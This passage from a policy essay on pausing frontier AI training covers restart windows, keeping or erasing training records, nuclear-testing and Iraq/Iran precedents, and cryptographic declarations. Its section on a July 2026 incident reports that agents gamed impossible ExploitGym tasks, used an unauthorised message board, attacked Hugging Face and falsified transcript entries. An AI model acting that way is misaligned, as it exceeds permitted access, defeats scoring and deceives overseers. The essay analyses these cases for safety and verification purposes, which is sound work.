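Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, that limits them to monitoring that would be expected to uncover continuing cheating at a rate of 0.0556 findings a month. The resulting critical window is 6.89 months, below which the agreement is no longer worth its cost to both countries.

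With no restart delay, the follower's catch-up time reaches the critical value at month 18.9. Any delay in restarting brings that date forward sharply.

| Leader's restart time | Catch-up time needed | Last month of supportable cooperation | Same, if monitoring costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| One month | 7.89 months | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| Two months | 8.89 months | 10.9 | 25.4 |

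Each extra month of restart time shortens the agreement by about four months, because the follower's catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for each month the pause lasts. In this example, the agreement would not work even on its first day if restart time were above 5.1 months (12 minus 6.89). If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible whatever the restart time.

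Gan chose nearly all of these inputs. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time follow judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the payoffs and monitoring cost are illustrative. There is no evidence for the values that countries are assumed to place on survival and strategic control. Gan describes the dates as boundaries for the stated inputs and warns against reading them as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The model's structure is more useful than the dates, particularly its subtraction of a country's own restart time.

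How slow a restart negotiators can accept depends heavily on how fast computing power grows and how similar the rivals are. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the last supportable month would fall from 18.9 to 10.9, the same drop that two months of restart delay causes. If chips stopped accumulating, the follower's catch-up time would not shrink. The MIRI draft would allow its governing council to cap chip production, and a strict cap would leave negotiators much more room to accept a slow restart. Similar rivals would leave them less room. A follower six months behind but with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, which is below the critical window even if no records are erased.

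Whether a breakout is decisive also depends on which loss matters most. Gan treats being overtaken as that loss. In one simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. The leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, because it restarts with far better research. If reaching that point first matters most, the follower's breakout is not decisive in this example, and a slow restart does less harm.

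At the minimum level of monitoring, a follower that cheated despite the deterrent would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as the countries would pay for. A government that fears a single successful breakout more than it values the bargain therefore has a strong reason to lengthen catch-up time by other means, such as restricting records.

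In the model, the follower's training records support its research, and the leader's records add to diffusion when their contents leak. Gan finds that cutting the follower's own research speed by 25 per cent adds 1.5 months to its catch-up time at the start of the pause, and that halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. A 10 per cent cut in either adds roughly 0.6 months. So protecting the leader's files from foreign spies can delay a breakout by the follower about as much as erasing the follower's own files.

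The value of a recipe can be put into the same terms. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. For example, a follower that lost an eight-month lead in methods, worth a factor of 2.1 to 3.3 in computing power on the two lower estimates, would do its own research 31 to 45 per cent more slowly. By Gan's formula, that would add roughly two to four months to its catch-up time. Destroying records therefore causes a delay about as long as the restart delays that are so damaging in the table above, and the outcome depends on who suffers which delay.

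### Three cases

The next table is an illustration that applies the subtraction to a breach one year into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time is 8.6 months. Its assumptions are that the leader could restart in one month with its records, that losing records adds two months for either side, and that sanctions or sabotage would take four months to stop a cheat.

| Case | Rival's catch-up time | Delay before the response works | Response window |
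|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep their records | 8.6 months | 1 month | 7.6 months |
| 1. Both sides lose their records | 10.6 months | 3 months | 7.6 months |
| 2. The leader erases, the cheat keeps a copy | 8.6 months | 3 months | 5.6 months |
| 3. Both sides lose their records, and the response is sanctions or disruption | 10.6 months | 4 months | 6.6 months |

#### Case 1: destruction slows both sides equally

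If destroying records sets both sides back by the same number of months, the window does not change, because the extra time the follower needs to catch up equals the extra time the leader needs to restart. Destruction then adds nothing to deterrence, and both countries lose know-how.

The cancellation is exact only if losing the recipe adds a fixed delay, such as the two months it takes to rewrite code and rediscover settings. If the loss made every later step slower, the longer of the two times would grow by more. For example, if every step took 50% longer, the catch-up time would rise from 8.6 to 12.9 months and the restart time from one month to 1.5, widening the window from 7.6 to 11.4 months. The real effect is probably a mixture, because rebuilding tools causes a one-off delay while less efficient methods slow all later work.

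There is also no reason to expect the losses to be equal, since the leader has more unpublished know-how to lose. Gan shows that a leader that restarts stays ahead only if it then moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Erasing its best methods would reduce the leader's margin, but that margin is wide in Gan's example, where the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed for the same capability and date.

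#### Case 2: the cheat kept a copy

Here the cheat's catch-up time does not change but the honest party's restart takes longer, so the window shrinks by the full added delay. In the table it falls to 5.6 months, below the critical 6.89, so an agreement that both sides would have kept at month 12 is no longer supportable. The agreement would have lasted until month 14.8 with a one-month restart, but with a three-month restart it would end at about month 7, judging by the catch-up times Gan reports.

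Insisting on more thorough erasure does not protect the honest party, because erasing its own records more thoroughly lengthens its restart. It needs confidence that the other side has not hidden a copy. A government that doubts the other side's declaration will be tempted to keep a copy too. If both do, they are in the same position as without the rule, except that each is now hiding a violation.

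An agreement could reduce the damage from a hidden copy by keeping the records intact but out of reach. If a party can recover its own files within days of a proven breach, its restart time is short, and the rival gains no advantage over that party from its hidden copy.

#### Case 3: the response is sanctions or disruption

Gan's leader answers cheating by racing. The MIRI draft gives governments other responses, which start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the offender's AI development. A government that cuts off chip supplies or disables a data centre does not need its own runbooks to do so. The restart time drops out of the subtraction, and what replaces it is the time that enforcement takes:

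response window = rival's breakout time − time to stop it by other means

Erasure then looks much better. If the cheating side really lost its records, the window widens by the full delay, from 4.6 to 6.6 months in the illustration. If it kept a copy, the window is no shorter than before. The critical value of 6.89 months no longer applies, because Gan derived it from what each side gets in a race. The relevant measure of time is also slightly different, because Scher and colleagues worry about anyone building superintelligence, so they want a long breakout time for every country, including the leader.

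This case depends on governments being able to stop the offender. They have a good chance if the breakout happens openly in declared data centres, and Scher and colleagues favour gathering chips into declared sites partly because such sites are easier to watch and disable. Governments would have to find a hidden cluster first, and sanctions may take years to hurt a large economy. Economic pressure on the United States or China would come mostly from the other, which complicates any threat to use it.

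Gan's model gives a further reason to take the third case seriously. A threat to restart deters the follower only if the leader would rather race than wait, as it would under the payoffs in the main example. But when Gan inserts the risks of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader prefers to keep waiting, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement can then be supported only until month 10.4. A government that believes a race is more dangerous is therefore less protected by its ability to restart, and has less reason to keep the records for that purpose.

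Safety research has a larger effect than the records do in this model. If an agreement commits both countries to the same safety research and verifies it, the last supportable month moves from 18.9 to 25.5, which more than offsets a month of restart delay at the baseline. This is another reason to exempt safety records, since sharing them would help both countries do the research.

Few governments would give up the option of restarting as a last resort. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who suspect a covert project may have to weigh the risk that it succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. As long as they have that option, restart time still matters somewhat, even under an agreement that relies on sanctions, and each government has a reason to keep its own records accessible.

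## What a safe restart would need from the records

A government that resumes training because a rival has cheated wants its records back at once. One that resumes because the pause has achieved its purpose has more time and mainly wants to avoid the dangers that led to the pause. The two would probably want different records.

### The conditions for lifting a pause

Scher and colleagues leave the exact terms for a restart open but suggest four conditions. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would need a track record of solving problems over several years. Researchers would have to agree on which methods work for superintelligence. States would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation. A globally monitored project would have to carry out further development with due caution. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment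 or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so records for the restart might have to last for decades.

The two conditions about alignment depend most on old records. During the pause, researchers could experiment only on existing models and on new ones below the training limit, so most of what they could learn about how larger training runs go wrong would come from models that existed before the halt and the files about them. Researchers would also need records to check their methods. If someone claimed to be able to tell from a model's behaviour whether its training had rewarded cheating, researchers could check the claim against the scoring programs and logs from that training. Without those records, they could test the method only on small models trained for the purpose, and would not know whether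 it worked on large ones.

The monitored project would have some use for old training recipes, but it could start from public methods and rebuild the rest. Controls on misuse and proliferation don't depend on old records, though officials would have to guard those records too.

When the pause ended, people could want the records for three purposes. Developers might want to repeat an earlier training run. Investigators might want to explain why earlier models misbehaved. Reviewers would have to judge new safety cases, in which a developer argues from evidence that its next model will be safe enough to train or use.

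Repeating an old run could be a cautious first step in a restart, though it also has an obvious commercial purpose. Before trying anything larger, a team could retrain a known model with the old data and settings, then compare the loss curve and the model's behaviour with the originals. A mismatch would be a warning that something in the team's tools had changed.

### What investigators learned from OpenAI's logs

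The investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows how preserved logs can explain misbehaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a message board they had set up without permission. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

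The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

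OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR instead concluded from the logs that many agents were already confident their tasks had no solution, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. Within hours they had found a way to produce the hidden codes, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check. Investigators found this mistaken belief in the agents' reasoning and messages, and Hugging Face's own records of the intrusion could hardly have revealed it.

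The motive matters to anyone planning the next training run. A developer that thought its agents wanted the answers might just hide the answers better. If the agents acted as they did because the tasks were impossible and they feared a strict scorer, the developer would have to change the tasks and the scoring.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful act does not prove that a model has bad aims, because the model may have had a benign reason. A simple filter may stop a confused model, but a model that is deliberately subverting its developer will get around it. METR's transcripts help distinguish the two. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers, so confusion alone doesn't explain what they did.

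Later investigators would need the raw logs, because a selection can mislead. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196, found by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board, and METR revised its report significantly. For example, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, and those agents made mistakes. Future researchers with better tools could recheck the raw logs, but they could not recover details left out of a summary.

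On 6 July, after an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the software repository through which agents had been passing messages. This erased an earlier message board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date, though OpenAI said that no critical steps were missing. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and at least 96 contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. A developer that wants its logs to be useful after a pause therefore has to store them where its models cannot alter them, and copy them before its security staff clean up after an incident.

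METR could not explain how training had produced the behaviour, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. It also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had encrypted and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and one OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to cooperate in certain cases. The training tasks, scoring programs and logs from those months probably contain the explanation.

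METR wants independent investigators to have much wider access in such cases. The Decoder reports that METR would like them to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also sees value in ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data and retrains the model to see whether its behaviour changes. An ablation requires the original code, data and configuration, which someone breaking the pause would also need to build the model. Until the restart, investigators could run such tests only on smaller models.

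Past incidents could also help reviewers judge new safety cases. If a developer claimed that its monitoring software would detect agents conspiring, reviewers could run the software on the July transcripts and see how early it raised an alarm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments or fabricating results. Such cases could become a standard set of tests. A failure would be a good reason to refuse permission, but a pass would not prove much about a new model, since the transcripts record how older models behaved.

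### How the United States kept the ability to resume nuclear tests

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and its programme to stay ready to test again is the closest precedent for keeping the ability to restart. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) traces the idea to 1961, when the Soviet Union surprised the United States by resuming tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then made their support for future nuclear treaties conditional on the United States being able to resume as well. In November 1993, a month after a Chinese test, President Clinton signed a directive requiring the country to be able to test again within two to three years.

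Since then the official lead time has changed several times, mostly because officials changed their assumptions about the test. The table is based on the Department of Energy's 2011 report to Congress, *Nuclear Test Readiness*, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

| Period | Lead time | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1992 halt | About 18 months, often longer | A continuous testing programme |
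| From 1993 | 24 to 36 months | A fully instrumented test to solve a problem with a stockpiled weapon |
| 2006 | 24 months, possibly less for a simpler test | New funding and restored equipment |
| 2010 review | 6 to 10 months | A very simple test for political purposes, with safety and environmental rules waived |
| 2010 review | 24 to 36 months | A fully instrumented test, with the same waivers |
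| 2010 review | Up to 60 months | A test to develop a new capability, with the same waivers |
| From 2022 | 36 months | A weapon from the existing stockpile, limited instruments and no legal obstacles |

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Test Readiness Program* (2002) concluded that the ability to conduct a nuclear test within three years was "at risk". In five years, the Nevada test site and its contractors had lost nearly half of their employees with testing experience, and almost half of those who remained could retire within the next five. Existing staff could not fill at least 36 of the site's 209 key and critical positions. Manufacturers no longer supported some of the computers, and programmers would have had to rewrite hundreds of programs. The computer simulation that staff used to check their readiness could reproduce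 only the way they had run tests in 1992.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the weapons, generally accepted the audit's findings on readiness but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. It was confident that it could resume testing in time to deal with a technical problem. It also pointed out that most of the technical skill was in the weapons laboratories, which the audit had not examined, and that buying equipment before anyone had ordered a particular test would cost a lot and add little.

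Funding restored some of the capability that had been lost over time. From 2003, the agency updated its test plans, replaced expired components and repaired instruments. In 2006 it conducted an underground experiment that produced no nuclear yield but resembled a real test more closely than earlier experiments had. The Department of Energy judged that this work had restored a solid 24-month capability. Funding then fell, and since 2010 the programme has had no budget of its own. By 2011, 59 of 411 positions had nobody assigned to them. The department had no funded programme to train replacements and no way to evaluate their competence fully.

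The department's estimates of its readiness had held steady or improved since 2009. It explained that its equipment and preparations were no better than before, but that it had started to assume the president would declare a national emergency and waive most of the rules. A pause agreement could produce similarly misleading estimates if each government assessed its own restart time and could decide which safety steps to leave out.

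The reviewers mostly blamed the decline on departing staff, ageing equipment and unfinished safety studies. Locking training records away would not prevent any of these problems. The United States maintained some skills through permitted experiments with no nuclear yield, and had conducted 34 of them by May 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Training runs below the limit could similarly maintain many of AI engineers' skills.

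The programme also suggests that safety work could take longer than technical preparation. In 2002 the test site had not finished several safety studies that new rules required. One review estimated that a single study covering all of them would take 28 months, longer than the lower end of the official lead time. The National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2012 that safety, health and environmental rules affected the lead time more than the technical work did. If the same were true of AI, missing incident logs would delay the safety review, but a missing runbook might not delay a lawful restart at all, because engineers could rewrite it during the review.

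The comparison has limits. The United States wanted to be able to respond to a rival's test or repair its weapons, and its scientists already understood the main dangers of testing. AI developers would be restarting work that had been stopped because of its dangers.

### Whether old records would still be useful

Some of the nuclear evidence supports the view that old records lose value. By 2011, the department found the skills of its retired testers "of less utility in the modern technology environment". AI methods have changed faster than nuclear testing did. After ten years, a runbook for 2026 chips might describe machines that no longer exist, and much of the training code might not run.

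Data seem to last better than procedures. The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped. When President Trump suggested in late 2025 that it might start again, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that resuming tests would help Russia and China catch up, because the United States had conducted far more tests and had much better computational tools. If he is right, the country was still benefiting from its old tests 33 years after the last one. A pause that banned research into better training methods would also slow the ageing of AI records, because the old methods would stay competitive for longer.

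A change of method would be a more serious problem. MIRI's staff reject present methods for building superintelligence, so a restart that satisfied them would presumably use different ones. Records of the old methods would then do little for a lawful restart, but would still help anyone breaking the agreement, who would want whatever works soonest. That is a strong argument against preserving runbooks and configurations for the sake of safety.

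It applies less to incident logs. The July agents cheated because they were trying to get a good score on tasks they could not complete. Any future system that learns by pursuing a score could cheat for the same reason, whatever its design. A system built on entirely different principles might not, and the logs would then be mainly of historical interest. Nobody can know in advance which kind the restart would involve, and storing the logs is a small burden compared with repeating the incidents.

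### Whether a slow restart would be safer

Another argument for losing the records is that a slow restart would be safer. A team that had to rebuild its methods could not return to the frontier on the day the agreement ended. It would train smaller models first and have time to study each one. A government might also be less tempted to end the pause early if it knew the restart would be slow. The nuclear figures give some support to the safety argument, because the quickest option, at 6 to 10 months, was a test with few instruments and many waived rules, from which scientists would have learned little.

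Losing its records does not make a team more careful. The team might spend its effort repairing crashed jobs instead of studying the model's behaviour. It could also repeat old safety failures, because it would not know which tasks had taught earlier models to cheat. Under commercial or military pressure, it might shorten the safety review to make up for lost time. A slow restart also leaves an honest party less time to answer a breach, as in Gan's model.

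An agreement could slow the restart more directly by raising the FLOP limit in steps and requiring a new safety case before each one. That would work whether or not developers still had their records, and every party could see the pace. The monitored project that Scher and colleagues propose could apply such a schedule, because a single body would decide when to take each step. Erasing records for the same purpose would slow each developer by an unknown amount, and would not slow one that had kept a copy. It would be worth considering only if negotiators doubted that governments would follow the schedule once the pause had ended.

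### Which records serve safety and which serve capability

The case for keeping a record depends on whether it would help people understand past failures or only help them train the next model. Three of the six kinds of record would do both.

| Record | Mainly serves | What it would contribute to a safe restart |
|---|---|---|
| Runbook | Capability | Saved time, and procedures for halting a run |
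| Postmortem | Both | Accounts of how models misbehaved, alongside accounts of crashes and faulty chips |
| Configuration | Capability | The settings for repeating a known run or an ablation |
| Training code | Both | The tasks and scoring programs that shaped a model's behaviour, alongside code that spreads work over chips |
| Experiment logs | Both | Evidence of when a behaviour first appeared in training, alongside results on efficiency |
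| Safety records | Safety | Evaluations, transcripts and incident reports for testing new safety cases |

Negotiators could divide the mixed records by content. Scoring programs and logs of misbehaviour could go with the safety records, which researchers would need to read during the pause, while the code for running thousands of chips could go with the runbooks. The division would be imperfect, because the tasks and scoring that explain a model's cheating could also help a rival. OpenAI withheld as intellectual property some details of how it trained the main model in the July attack, although those details might have helped explain the agents' behaviour.

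Developers would probably do much of the sorting because they know their files best, but they would not be neutral. A company that feared a lawsuit could classify embarrassing logs as capability records, hoping the agreement would require it to erase them, unless a legal duty to keep evidence prevented it. A company that wanted to keep its best methods could label them as safety research. Outside reviewers would have to check samples of both groups, including the most sensitive files, before anyone locked or destroyed the records.

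## Whether anyone can show that every copy has been declared

Reviewers can sort only the records that a developer shows them, and inspectors can lock, move or erase only the files they know about. Inspectors have to judge whether a declaration is correct, meaning that everything on the list is as described, and whether it is complete, meaning that the list leaves nothing out. They can test correctness by opening a sample of the listed files, but the files they would need to find to test completeness are not on the list. Completeness matters a great deal here because, as the worked cases based on Gan's model showed, an undeclared copy on one side shortens the response window of a rival that honestly gave up its own records.

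### Why files are harder to count than chips

Scher and colleagues think inspectors can keep track of AI chips because the chips are expensive and specialised, come from a concentrated supply chain, and are needed in thousands for frontier training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend following chips through that supply chain in preference to searching for secret data centres. With any physical item, inspectors can draw up a balance:

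items that should remain = items made or bought − items used up − items destroyed

If a country bought 10,000 chips and inspectors can find only 9,000, they know that 1,000 are unaccounted for. They cannot check files this way, because copying a file uses up nothing and leaves the original unchanged. An inspector who watches a developer erase a thousand copies of a runbook still does not know how many are left.

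Copies also multiply without anyone intending to hide them. Companies back up their servers every night. An engineer who downloads a project using the most common software for managing code usually receives its whole history. Contractors and chip suppliers may hold configurations or fault reports, and staff paste extracts into messages. A model trained on a company's internal code may reproduce some of it on request, so its weights could be a partial copy of the records.

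Even an honest developer may fail to declare every copy. Suppose 300 copies of a file exist and a careful search has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the search finds all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. The developer would probably sign a false declaration in good faith, and an inspector who later found a missing copy would struggle to tell whether the developer had overlooked it or hidden it.

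Scher and Thiergart face a similar problem with model weights, since some rules on the use of AI require inspectors to know about every running copy of a model. They would prefer to keep the weights from ever leaving the data centre that produced them, with security strong enough to stop even the developer's own staff from removing them. They rate this as moderately feasible within one to five years. It would come too late for training records, which engineers have been reading and editing for years on machines outside any such secure area.

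### What Iraq could not prove

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to destroy them under international supervision. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to check that it did, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM's *Letter Dated 27 January 1999* (1999) describes how a committee of senior Iraqi officials decided to declare only part of the stocks and keep the documents needed to revive the programmes later. In June 1991, IAEA inspectors photographed nuclear equipment that Iraq had hidden. The committee then had some of the undeclared weapons destroyed in secret.

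Iraq admitted only in March 1992 that it had destroyed weapons it had kept back. It told UNSCOM that nobody had made any written or visual record, because it had not expected to have to prove the destruction to anyone. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute, Iraq had kept back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

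Iraq also said that it had ordered the destruction of all its documents on these programmes. UNSCOM never found the order, and doubted that any government would erase all trace of research that had cost billions of dollars. In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run much of the weapons effort, fled to Jordan. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) describes what followed. On 20 August UNSCOM's chairman complained in public that Iraq had not handed over a single document. An Iraqi general then asked him to stop at a farm on his way to the airfield. The chairman's team found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer diskettes, videotapes and missile parts there in a locked chicken house. UNSCOM counted "well over half a million pages", most of them on the nuclear programme. A later statement in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Documents* refers to millions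 of pages.

Iraq later conceded that in 1991 a "high authority" had told the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important documents, which the directors took to mean those on production technology. These papers, which Iraq took the most trouble to save, were its nearest equivalent to an AI developer's runbooks. Security officers collected the boxes without written orders and gave no receipts, so inspectors had no paper trail to follow.

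The cache contained nothing from the Ministry of Defence or the headquarters of the state body that ran the weapons industry. The farm's manager told inspectors that security officers had taken over the site about ten days before the visit, and aerial images showed that several shipping containers had left shortly beforehand. UNSCOM concluded that somebody had sorted the documents before inspectors saw them.

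The table compares four of Iraq's claims with what UNSCOM found.

| Iraq's claim | What UNSCOM established | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| It had destroyed all its documents | More than half a million pages survived at the farm | Where the central archives were |
| It had destroyed 89 missiles in secret | It had destroyed 83, and inflated the figure to hide its own engine production | How many engines it had built |
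| The remains of 45 chemical warheads lay at one site | Iraq had planted about 25 of the nose cones there | How many warheads had held each biological agent |
| It had destroyed 157 biological bombs | The remains accounted for less than a third | How many it had made |

The missile figure shows the risk of accepting any destruction that no one witnessed. Iraq overstated what it had destroyed, which made its accounts balance and concealed a second programme. A developer could hide a log in the same way, by moving it elsewhere and claiming to have erased it.

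UNSCOM was good at proving particular Iraqi statements false. In July 1998 an inspector at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document implying that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials immediately took the document back. Such discoveries reduced UNSCOM's confidence in the rest of the declaration but could not establish a total. Iraq could hand over more papers, but these could not show that nothing else remained. Another *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) from UNSCOM reports that in late November 1995 Iraq offered a junior engineer's diary as evidence that it had destroyed some bombs. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either demonstrate that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the information that any such demonstration would need.

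Inspectors left that year and returned in late 2002 under UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM. A 173-page UNMOVIC working document dated 6 March 2003, two weeks before the American-led invasion, still listed unresolved questions (UNMOVIC, 2003). UNMOVIC later judged in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that the UN system had largely succeeded in disarming Iraq and had deterred it from starting again. Iraq had therefore given up much more than it could prove. UNMOVIC concluded that "proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". It contrasted Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in, and whose declarations other governments accepted.

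Companies routinely delete old data to save space or to limit what a court can demand. If a developer deleted training records while governments were still negotiating, even innocently, it would be in Iraq's position, with no witnessed account of what it had erased. An agreement would therefore need to ban deletion from well before the inventory until inspectors had seen it. The ban would also protect developers that wanted others to believe their declarations.

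### The archive in a Tehran warehouse

In Iran's case, outsiders learned of the records because spies stole some of them. On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and spent more than six hours cutting through safes. They left with 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2019). *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that the discs held another 55,000 files, including photographs and videos. Israeli officials told these Harvard researchers that the agents had taken about a fifth of the archive.

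Iran calls the archive a fabrication and says it would be absurd to leave such material in "some random warehouse". The Harvard group could not be certain that the archive was genuine, because its members saw only documents that Israel had selected, could not read Farsi, and had no expert in authentication. They still found the case for its authenticity convincing, because the documents were detailed and matched what was already public.

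If the archive is real, it shows how much inspectors can miss. In December 2015, after years of inquiry, the IAEA concluded that Iran's weapons work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. Arnold and colleagues say this was wrong. The documents appear to show that by late 2003 Iran had completed a weapon design and was preparing factories to make it, although it had hardly begun to produce the nuclear material. Israeli officials believe that Iran organised the archive in 2015 and 2016, around the time the IAEA was closing its inquiry. Iranian staff indexed hundreds of binders and put them in shipping containers on flatbed trailers, ready to be moved immediately, and very few officials knew where they were.

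Arnold and colleagues infer that Iran wanted at least the option of returning to weapons work. The careful indexing of the papers makes this plausible, but governments also keep files out of habit, and the archive contains little about Iran's activities after the mid-2000s. Either way, Iran kept the instructions for a forbidden programme through an international settlement that was supposed to account for it.

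A hidden set of training records would be much harder to find. The chicken house and the warehouse each held enough paper to need containers. As plain text, at 3,000 characters a page, Iran's 55,000 stolen pages would take up about 165 megabytes, and the half a million pages from the Iraqi farm about 1.5 gigabytes. Either would fit on a cheap memory stick. Iran's archive was also easier to steal because it was all in one place, whereas a developer could hide copies of the same files in several.

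### What a cryptographic commitment can prove

An agreement could at least prevent a developer from changing its declaration later. Companies would resist giving a rival government a full list of their experiments, but they could instead give it a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the list that reveals none of its contents but exposes any later change. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, typically 256 or 512 bits. Anyone with the file can compute the code, but nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the code or to construct a second file with the same code.

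A toy example shows how one code can stand for a whole inventory. Suppose a developer has four records, represented by the numbers 14 (a runbook), 52 (a postmortem), 37 (a configuration) and 81 (an experiment log). To combine two numbers, our made-up rule is to square the first, add three times the second, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101.

| What the developer combines | Calculation | Remainder |
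|---|---|---|
| Runbook and postmortem | 14² + 3 × 52 = 352 | 49 |
| Configuration and experiment log | 37² + 3 × 81 = 1,612 | 97 |
| The two results | 49² + 3 × 97 = 2,692 | 66 |

The developer publishes only the number 66 on the day the agreement takes effect. Some years later, inspectors ask to see the configuration. The developer gives them the configuration, 37, along with the numbers 81 and 49. The inspectors repeat the last two calculations, get 66, and know that this is the configuration the developer committed to. If the developer had changed the 37 to 38, they would have got 89. They don't need to open the other three records. Cryptographers call this arrangement a Merkle tree. The toy rule is too weak for real use because anyone could quickly find other numbers that lead to 66, but a proper hash function makes that search infeasible.

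Suppose the developer had left out a fifth record, a runbook for its largest training run. The inspectors' calculations would still end in 66, because the commitment proves only that the four records have not changed. Inspectors could not tell from it that a fifth existed, or that an engineer had taken a copy of the configuration home.

A rival could guess a short record from its code. The main settings of Meta's OPT-175B, for example, fit on one line, so a rival that knew the usual ranges could compute the codes for millions of plausible settings and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random number to each record before computing its code, and keep that number secret until it opens the record.

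### Opening a declaration one site at a time

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, describes a scheme of this kind designed for North Korea. The United States wants a full list of the country's nuclear sites before making concessions. North Korea fears the list would become a set of targets if talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the full list at the start and reveal it site by site as the talks advanced.

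The researchers lay a grid over North Korea with one point for every minute of latitude and longitude, which makes 7 × 60 × 6 × 60 = 151,200 points. Each point has its own place in a Merkle tree. North Korea commits to the details of the site at each point that has one, and to a statement that there is nothing at every other point. The researchers expect only 100 to 200 real sites, but an outsider cannot tell which points have them. Each entry has layers, so North Korea could first reveal a site's type and location and only later, before an inspection, the number of warheads. Each entry also includes a random number supplied by the other side, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number.

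The empty entries help show whether the declaration is complete. If American satellites saw suspicious activity at some point on the grid, the United States could name the point and North Korea would have to open the entry for it. If the entry was empty, inspectors would go and look. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure would give North Korea a reason to declare everything from the beginning. The cryptography commits the state to an answer for every place, but detecting a false answer requires satellites and inspectors.

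Related schemes also depend on physical objects. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) applied the idea to warhead stocks and identified correctness and completeness as the challenge. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could commit to a limit on its missiles without a treaty and then show, under satellite observation, that randomly chosen silos are empty. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a digital "passport" for each warhead, which would let a state prove it is within its limits without disclosing the underlying data. Silos stay where they are and a warhead can be in only one place at a time, but a file can be moved and can exist in many places at once.

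Nobody could list every place a runbook might be stored, since anyone can buy another memory stick. But negotiators could list all the events that must have produced records. Each entry might cover one cluster of chips for one week, and the developer would have to commit either to the records of what ran there or to a statement that the chips were idle. To hide a record, the developer would then have to make a false statement about a known cluster in a known week, which inspectors have some means of checking.

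### Checking the inventory against logs

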